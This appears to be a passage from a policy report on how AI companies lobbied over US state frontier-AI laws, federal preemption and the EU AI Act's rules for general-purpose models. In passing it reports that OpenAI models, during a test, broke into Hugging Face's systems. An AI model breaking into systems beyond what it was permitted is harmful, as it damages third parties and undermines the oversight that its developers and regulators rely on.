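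The expert report explains those cuts even less well. It supported outside evaluation, which legislators removed. It favoured thresholds that officials could readily update, but the attorney general lost that power. It expressed doubts about thresholds based on the developer, yet the revenue threshold rose fivefold. According to San Francisco Public Press, it also supported protecting contractors who report dangers. The report did urge caution about publishing security weaknesses, so it may have helped the associations win less detailed disclosures. It mainly influenced what Wiener and the committee added in July.

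Hochul may plausibly have wanted New York's law to match California's, so that companies could follow one set of definitions in two large states. Adopting a text that another state has tested also saves work. But uniformity was not her only aim, because she did not accept California's 15-day deadline, and New York's law creates a new office with its own rules. She also chose to match the weaker law. The two states' rules on stolen weights could have been identical if California had amended its law instead, though she could not make that happen.

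OpenAI and its allies were asking for the same alignment, so the text alone doesn't show whether it reflects their influence or her own preference. A memo from her staff written before the lobbying began might show which.

The sponsors' willingness to compromise mattered in both states. Gandhi's comments suggest that Encode accepted part of the companies' argument about whistleblowers. Gounardes was happy with the result in New York but wanted to return to the issue. A sponsor who expects a second chance may give up a good clause to get a first law passed. The committee's long defence of the July audit rule, and the effort to find a workable start date, suggest that its staff meant the rule seriously and not as a bargaining chip.

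These explanations can reinforce each other. A company's objection carries more weight if the governor might veto the bill, and sponsors concede more easily when they can present the change as following an expert report or another state's law. The most likely explanation for most of the September edits is that Wiener accepted opponents' requests in order to protect a bill he had already designed around Newsom's objections.

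### Whether industry decides

Trade groups fought Illinois's SB 315 and lost by lopsided margins, which is evidence against the claim that the AI industry simply decides what states may pass. California had planned to give auditors until 2030 to prepare, then abandoned the idea. Less than a year after Newsom signed California's mild SB 53, Illinois made audits compulsory from 2028. SB 53 did not limit how strict later states' laws could be, whereas Virginia's privacy law did for several of the states that copied it.

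Every state frontier-model law enacted so far has had support from at least one leading laboratory, either for the bill or for its final approach. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, OpenAI lobbied New York to adopt California's terms, and both companies backed Illinois's bill. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had only Anthropic's cautious approval. Four bills are too few to show that a laboratory's support is necessary, and the companies may have endorsed bills that were going to pass anyway. That is especially plausible in Illinois, where the votes were nearly unanimous.

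Disagreement between laboratories and trade associations also matters, because it lets a legislator regulate the largest developers and still say that some of them approve. The two can differ because an association has to speak for members that dislike any new rules, while a laboratory that already publishes a safety framework may care more about having the same rules everywhere. This division has not yet helped legislators pass a state law that requires outside checks on the substance of a company's safety work or creates a power to stop a release.

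Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until January 2028, so its opponents have more than a year to ask the state legislature for a delay, or to persuade Congress to override the law before an auditor finishes a first report.

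## The fight over a federal rule and the blocking of state laws

Companies that object to Illinois's audits can fight them in Illinois or ask Congress to preempt every state's AI laws at once. Some companies have been asking Congress to do this since 2025. Congress has refused so far, but the companies have had more success with the president.

### The case for a single rule

A company that sells the same model in all 50 states would rather not follow 50 different sets of rules. Donald Trump made this argument in an executive order in December 2025 and added that a patchwork of laws is hardest on start-ups. The burden depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer spends $2 million a year complying with its first state law. If nine more states copy that law and each adds $50,000 in filing costs, the total is $2.45 million. If each of the nine instead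 requires different tests costing $1 million, the total is $11 million.

Even $11 million is about 2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold in the California and New York laws, and most of the duties don't apply to start-ups below that threshold. The cost argument is stronger against other state AI laws, such as rules on automated hiring, which can apply to small firms.

Supporters also point to China. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that burdensome state laws on American companies could benefit China. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes for a light federal law "that addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation". A state law that kept a model off the market could slow the United States in a race with China, but the frontier laws in force or due to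 take effect mostly require documents, reports and audits.

### The case against

Opponents object most to blocking state laws without a federal standard to replace them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) research on past preemption laws found that Congress does not usually override the states without a federal replacement, and that differences between state laws have rarely been enough to justify preemption. Preemption laws have tended to pass when supporters of regulation could strike a deal with companies that feared additional state rules more than any single federal rule.

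The other main argument is that states can test ideas before the whole country adopts them. In 1932, Justice Louis Brandeis compared this to running a laboratory. Phillips-Robins and Singer (*The State of State AI Law*, 2025) noted that states could produce the patchwork companies fear, but could also converge on similar principles and lay the groundwork for a national standard. So far, California, New York and Illinois have mostly converged.

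Anthropic has moved further from preemption over time. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for "surgical" preemption that would cover only the safety functions in the federal law and leave matters such as child safety to the states. Anthropic would still have accepted a federal law as strict as its own proposal, which included fines tied to global revenue (Quartz, 2026). In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

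If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour deadline if the federal rule were only a floor, but would lose it if the rule were also a ceiling.

OpenAI's "reverse federalism" would also end with federal law preempting state law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the company's June blueprint described preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the federal system would need. If Congress followed the blueprint, state rules could disappear before the federal system worked.

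### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to that year's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. Putting the clause in the budget bill gave it a better chance of passing, because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, and a Republican who disliked the clause would have to vote against the president's whole tax and spending programme to stop it.

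The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, later said she had not known about the AI clause and would have voted no. Because the bill passed by one vote, she could have forced her party's leaders to remove the clause.

The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium, though this is not evidence that they wrote it. Its supporters said it would prevent inconsistent state laws and protect America's position against China, according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*.

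Senate rules require each part of such a bill to affect the federal budget, so Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of a new fund would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

The opposition included people whom Republican senators could not easily ignore. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did more than 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors. They had a direct interest, since the clause would have taken away their own powers. Child-safety groups feared losing laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and musicians feared losing laws against AI imitations of their voices.

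Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times*. He sympathised with its aims but called ten years "far too blunt an instrument", and asked instead for a federal transparency standard for frontier developers. The industry was therefore publicly divided before the vote.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whose home state of Tennessee had passed a law protecting musicians' voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on child safety and people's likenesses, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics pointed out that a company could use that phrase to attack almost any exempted law. Blackburn dropped the deal a day later and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in moving to strike the whole moratorium.

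On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed. Without Blackburn's support the moratorium was probably going to fail, and its supporters had little to gain from voting on the record for an unpopular measure. The vote is better evidence that the coalition had made the moratorium embarrassing to defend.

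### From the defence bill to an executive order

Supporters next tried to add the clause to the annual defence bill. This time they needed 60 votes in the Senate. The Institute for Law & AI calculated that seven Democrats would have to agree and judged the attempt unlikely to succeed. In early December 2025, House Republican leaders gave up on including the clause.

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on that list, asked two other agencies to look for grounds to override state rules, and told White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

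An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override state laws, but an agency can override them only if Congress has given it that power. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law on other grounds, such as restricting free speech or unfairly burdening trade between states, but it has to win the case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal attempt since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

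The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but the order did not stop states from passing AI laws. New York passed its final RAISE text in March, and Illinois required audits in July despite the administration's opposition. In September Governor Newsom signed two more California bills. One requires a state agency to designate independent bodies to assess the risks of new frontier models by 2028, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, IAPP reported.

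The order may have kept some legislators from introducing bills, particularly in Republican states, where they have more reason to avoid a dispute with Trump. Doug Fiefia of Utah publicly resisted White House pressure, but there is no public count of legislators who quietly gave in.

### The House draft of June 2026

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, offered federal duties in exchange for preemption, which the moratorium had not done. It also shortened the bar on state laws from ten years to three.

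The proposed federal bar covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would probably have suspended California's and New York's frontier AI laws, which regulate developers, while leaving states more room to regulate how hospitals or employers use AI. Rules on development would have been hard to separate from rules on use, because a rule about a chatbot's behaviour can require its developer to retrain it.

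House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, even though Trahan is a Democrat. The speed suggests that many objected to preemption on principle, since few could have studied all 269 pages in that time.

### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Lawmakers could not easily dismiss them as uninformed or hostile, because they know more than most campaigners about what the laboratories are building and have a financial interest in its success.

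Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in the second week of September seems to have had more effect in Congress. Within days, news emerged that Cruz, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill. Thune's involvement mattered because, as majority leader, he decided which bills reached the Senate floor. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that they might introduce it the following week.

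The senators had other reasons to act besides Coxon's warning. In July an OpenAI test had led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Senator Josh Hawley was opening an investigation. On 9 September OpenAI emailed several congressional offices, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". The resignation may have persuaded senators to speed up work they would have done anyway.

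Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

### How the Senate talks stalled

Senators discussed giving the commerce secretary power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to an aide and a lobbyist quoted in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Lawyers call the obligation to take such steps a duty of care. It would apply even where no rule specified exactly what to do, so the law could cover new risks, but developers would be less sure whether they had complied.

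The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This resembled the bargains that have produced preemption laws before. Companies would have avoided a growing number of state rules, and supporters of regulation would have gained a blocking power that no state law contains.

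Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the senators soon disagreed about how far to go. On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The published accounts do not show whether lobbying caused the breakdown. An approaching election and a hostile president would have made agreement difficult anyway.

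That same day, the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. In August, the administration had shared a voluntary security framework with a handful of technology companies but had not published it. More than two dozen advocacy groups from left and right asked for its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. A company that helps shape an unpublished framework avoids a recorded vote and the public comments that a formal regulation would attract.

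### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He followed it on 30 November with an outline for legislation:

- Risk assessments each time a company starts training a new frontier model or begins using one internally.
- Compulsory testing by government agencies or outside bodies that they license.
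- Independent evaluators inside each frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee.
- A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Government power to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

Under the fourth proposal, a company that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it to help build a successor until at least 30 April. Amodei also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they had obeyed the new law.

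The outline goes well beyond the state laws and the bill that Anthropic circulated in October, but some safety researchers still found it too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported the assessments, testing and embedded evaluators but wanted a pause in AI research and a deal with China. Using its model, the group estimated that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The estimate is very uncertain, but it gives lawmakers a rough idea of how much time the rule would add.

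Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The economic argument is sound, though limited. A $5 million compliance bill would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $5 billion a year and half the revenue of one with $10 million.

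However, Amodei wrote his proposals for frontier companies, and a revenue threshold like those in the state laws would exempt the small firms Sacks had in mind. It would also exempt small developers whose models might be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noted that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards. If Congress lowered the threshold to cover those models, Sacks's complaint would become stronger.

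Sacks's argument about costs falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The suspicion extends beyond the president's allies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) rejected Trump's view that AI needs no regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In September Sacks had also asked why laboratories needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Amodei answers that only a law can make every company comply. A laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. Still, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks and promised to try a 14-day waiting period. The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because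 the company's other research continued.

Other laboratories also called for limits on 30 November. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. By then, Brockman had helped fund a super PAC that campaigns for preemption and light regulation.

### What the companies won

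The supporters of preemption lost the only recorded Senate vote on the moratorium and then got help from the president through an executive order, which fits the pattern of venue shifting. The claim that the companies' lobbying caused the order is an inference, because Trump and Sacks already favoured light regulation and no published document traces the order to a company's request.

The order also gave companies less than they had sought from Congress, because they still have to comply with state laws unless a court strikes them down. But they gained a federal government willing to argue against those laws in court and in state capitals at public expense, and voluntary federal arrangements instead of binding ones. This gives a company that mainly wants to delay new duties much of the benefit of preemption.

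Companies took different sides, so it is misleading to count these events as wins or losses for "industry" as a whole. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, while four of the largest technology companies reportedly lobbied for it. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was asking for compulsory federal rules, and Sacks was attacking laboratories that his administration's order was supposed to help.

Insiders' warnings changed what Congress was discussing. In 2025 senators debated whether to stop states from regulating AI, and by September 2026 they were debating whether the federal government should be able to block a model. Participants themselves link Coxon's resignation to that change. The effect of public anger is harder to isolate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues, but the question combined fears about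 advanced AI with complaints about electricity bills.

None of this had produced a new federal safety law by 2 December.

### The bills and the next Congress

The main federal proposals had reached these stages:

- FRONTIER Act: Obernolte and Trahan introduced this bill, the core of their June draft, in July 2026.
- Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill: the negotiators had not agreed on a text when the talks stalled in September.
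- Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's AI bill: the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's ban on superintelligence: supporters were seeking co-sponsors in September.
- Cantwell's framework: she published principles in October, with a role for the federal government in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
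- A House Democrat's liability draft: released the same day as Cantwell's framework, it would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The year-end defence bill is a last chance to pass narrower measures. In his November essay, Amodei supported three proposals on chip exports, including the Chip Security Act, one of the bills listed in Anthropic's lobbying report.

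Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards lighter rules. The threat also gives companies a reason to focus their lobbying on Trump and a small group of Republicans, whatever the Democratic majority proposes.

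Democratic leaders have not agreed on who will write the legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen, had supported a joint committee of both chambers, and Schumer has not given his view. The choice matters to lobbyists because technology companies have long relationships with the existing committees, and a new committee would have new members and staff.

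Incoming committee chairs can open investigations without Republican votes or Trump's signature, and they have promised inquiries into AI companies, chip exports and the White House's links with industry. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas, including questions about whether industry pressure influenced export licences. It advises companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and state officials. Subpoenas could also produce emails and drafts that lobbying reports don't include, among them any that show who asked for the December order.

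## Lobbying on the EU rules for general-purpose models

The European Union began enforcing its AI Act of 2024 while Congress was still arguing about a federal AI law. The Act's rules for general-purpose models cover every frontier model and many weaker ones. Companies lobbied on these rules before the Act passed and again when the Commission had them turned into detailed guidance.

### How a European law is made

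Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose a law. Its staff consult the public and meet interest groups while they draft. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council. In the Parliament, lead members called rapporteurs draft changes, other members propose amendments, and the chamber votes on a position. In the Council, the 27 national governments agree on their own version. A company can therefore lobby members of Parliament in Brussels and ministries in 27 capitals at the same time.

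Negotiators from the three institutions then settle one text in closed meetings called trilogues. Lobbyists can't attend, so they need officials who will tell them what is under discussion and governments that will argue for them. After the law passes, they can try to influence the Commission's guidance and the bodies that write technical standards.

### From no rules to a separate category

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others unregulated. It had no rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for both harmless and risky purposes.

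Large developers wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk by itself. OpenAI asked them to drop an amendment that would have labelled systems high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. *Time* published the paper with Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023).

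In late 2022, the Council decided to apply some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the difficult questions to the Commission. In March 2023, Parliament's rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members of Parliament reported 67 meetings on AI that month, the most in any month of the lobbying campaign, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Observatory opposes corporate lobbying, so its documents and counts are stronger evidence than its conclusions.

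By June, Parliament had dropped the automatic high-risk label and instead created a category of "foundation models", whose developers would have to assess foreseeable risks. OpenAI supported the new category. The amendment it had opposed was gone, and a new exemption closely matched its request on hiring and education. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI had got what it asked for.

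OpenAI made its requests before the changes, which is evidence that it influenced them. But Google and Microsoft had argued the same thing, and the rapporteurs still proposed their high-risk label six months after OpenAI's paper. Axel Voss, a conservative member, also objected that the label would cover many harmless activities. OpenAI did not get everything it wanted. In May, days after asking Congress to license powerful models, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, then withdrew the threat.

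### Requests during the closed talks

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that companies had sent to governments during the trilogues. Meta's paper was 134 pages long and copied the layout of the negotiators' own working document, which sets the three institutions' texts side by side and leaves a fourth column for the compromise. Meta filled the fourth column with its own wording, a drafting effort that a small advocacy group would struggle to match.

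The US government sent suggested edits too. One would have let outside experts who check a model be "sufficiently" independent instead of fully independent.

On 13 October 2023, Microsoft urged negotiators to regulate only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that the negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. The Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside information. The timing suggests a leak, but Microsoft had already praised Parliament's "more targeted approach" and could have reached this position without inside information.

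### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the dispute.

France and Germany each had a start-up to protect. Mistral, a French developer founded that spring, had about 20 employees. Within about two months, its representatives had met the head of the Commission's technology department. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, was France's digital minister until 2022 and called for more regulation while in office. He now warned that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped start an open letter that 150 companies signed. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, according to Corporate Europe Observatory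 (2024).

The German developer Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. In its papers, the company asked governments to regulate uses of AI rather than the models, and German ministers adopted that position.

The start-ups had unusual access, but both governments also wanted a domestic AI industry and might have resisted the rules anyway. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French start-up, wrote after a dinner with President Macron that he had said something one week and seen the state announce it the next. His remark shows how quickly the French government could respond to founders, but he did not mention the AI Act.

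In February 2024, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The two companies already shared an interest in lighter rules, so the later deal is weak evidence of a secret arrangement.

### What the final Act contained

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

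| Request | Who made it | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose models | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Yes |
| No compulsory checks by independent experts | Microsoft | Yes |
| Self-regulation instead of binding rules on models | France, Germany, Italy | No, but developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply |
| No special tier for the most capable models | Google | No |
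| No disclosure about copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | No |
| No duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot | Microsoft, Google | No |
| Risk assessment for all foundation models | Parliament | Only for models with systemic risk |

Corporate Europe Observatory said that the start-ups and large technology companies had "captured" the process. How much they gained depends on the starting point, because developers ended up with fewer duties than in Parliament's June text but many more than in the 2021 proposal, which had none for these models. Mistral did well on either comparison. Its chief executive called the Act "perfectly manageable", and at the time only GPT-4 was thought to exceed the upper tier's threshold.

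### Who got the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in the first part of 2023, based on the Commission's published records. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them (87%), including ten with Google. Civil society groups had 12 and academics had one.

Members of Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI by 12 October. Of these, 185 (67%) were with business, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society's share fell from 13% to about 10%. These figures are incomplete because Parliament then required only committee chairs and members with a formal role on a law to publish their meetings.

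The Observatory later put the business share of the Commission's 2023 meetings at 78%. If it used the same method both times, officials must have held at least 11 more meetings with other groups after the first count. The Observatory does not explain the change. Both figures show unequal access, but neither can show what anyone asked for or whether officials agreed.

Public consultations are open to more people. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, collected 857 submissions to the Commission's AI consultations from 2020 and 2021. They could compare written comments with the same respondent's survey answers for 348 of these submissions. A language model scored the comments from 0 to 5 for concern about AI risks. Business associations seemed about one point more worried in their comments than in their survey answers.

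This could mean that associations emphasise risk in public to look responsible. It could also mean that the language model measured how much a text discussed risk rather than how worried its author was, since its safety scores were nearly identical on repeated runs but had almost no correlation with the survey answers (0.03). The researchers do not claim to have found deliberate exaggeration.

Research on EU agencies has found that experts and non-business groups take part more in early consultations, while regulated industries dominate later ones about implementation. The AI Act's most important late stage was the drafting of a code of practice.

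### Writing the code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but does not explain in detail how. The code of practice provides that detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show the Commission that it complies in some other way. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

Companies that build models had separate workshops with the experts. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, American firms made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations joined larger online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when organisers told them only minor changes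 were still possible.

Google complained that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, but they could make their case to the experts in smaller, separate meetings. The experts had some reason to hold these meetings, since only developers could say whether certain tests were practical. That does not explain why other groups had to wait so long for a workshop.

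The investigation traced several changes between the second and third drafts:

- Large-scale illegal discrimination moved from the risks that developers must assess to a list they may consider. Google and Microsoft had both asked for this, in identical words.
- Developers no longer had to carry out copyright checks on datasets from other companies. They only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".
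- A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

The request on discrimination is the best evidence of influence, because it was specific and came before the change. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or drew on the same paper. The experts may have had other reasons for the change, such as doubts about whether the Act allowed the duty.

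Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, told the Commission in March 2025 that the drafts reversed what lawmakers had intended, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The US government's mission to the EU, by contrast, called the code too burdensome, as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

LobbyControl and the Observatory also objected that the consultants who helped the Commission run the process had business ties to model developers. The two groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). A professor they consulted said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest.

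Developers also had power because they could refuse to sign the code. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that the Commission had come to measure success by whether big technology companies signed, so a company could win concessions by threatening not to. They also said that a few American companies had seen the latest text when other participants had not. Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until that year, but the article is an opinion piece and does not name its sources for the claim about access.

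Meta's behaviour fits their argument. In February 2025, months before the code of practice was final, Meta said it would not sign. But a day after the code came out on 10 July, it said it was still deciding, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. It refused later that month. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed, as EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

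The final code did not put discrimination back among the risks that every developer of a top-tier model must assess. But it does call for these developers to use independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Microsoft had opposed compulsory outside experts in 2023, and the Act left that requirement out. In 2025 Microsoft signed the code, which partly restored it.

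### The omnibus delays other rules

In summer 2025, technology companies and businesses that use AI pressed the Commission to delay the Act. The Commission refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. But that November, its Digital Omnibus included delays to parts of the Act alongside the changes to data protection.

The AI part became law in 2026. It postponed the rules for most high-risk uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

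Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) matched the omnibus to companies' lobbying messages and also covered the AI Act. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reported that seven of the eight main changes in that analysis closely matched what large technology companies wanted. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reported that five of those companies spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) called the omnibus a threat to privacy and other rights.

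Companies had asked for the delay, but governments were also unprepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 EU countries had told the Commission which office would be the main contact for enforcement. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late too. The delay helped hospitals, banks and employers that use AI as well as the companies that build frontier models, but those companies got no extra time for their main duties under the Act.

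### Enforcement begins

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale in the EU, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

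The unit that will use these powers has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then and now expected developers to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints, which advocacy groups could use much as Schrems used complaints about Facebook.

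### How the methods differ from Washington's

A company that wants to change an EU law can recruit a national government, which has a seat in the negotiations. This helped Mistral, which had about 20 employees, gain far more influence than its size would suggest. The largest American developers had help from the US government, which has no seat in the negotiations but sent letters and suggested edits. In February 2025 the Trump administration also issued an order threatening tariffs on foreign governments that tax or fine large technology companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

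Election spending matters much less in the EU. Voters do not elect commissioners, and many European countries limit political donations or, like France, ban companies from making them. The Observatory's long accounts of lobbying on the Act describe dinners, meetings and draft text, but no campaign money. A member of Parliament who supported strict rules for foundation models had no reason to expect anything like Leading the Future's $8.2 million campaign against Bores.

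Companies can also influence the rules through standards bodies, the private organisations that write the technical standards EU laws rely on. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Taking part requires time, expertise and some money, which favours large firms. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that consultants need not disclose their clients, so a company with one employee in a group might also have six or seven consultants there. This is a single anonymous account, and confidentiality rules make it hard to check.

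The Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on the code of practice only until an official European standard replaces it. The dispute over what developers must test and who checks the results could then start again in a standards committee.
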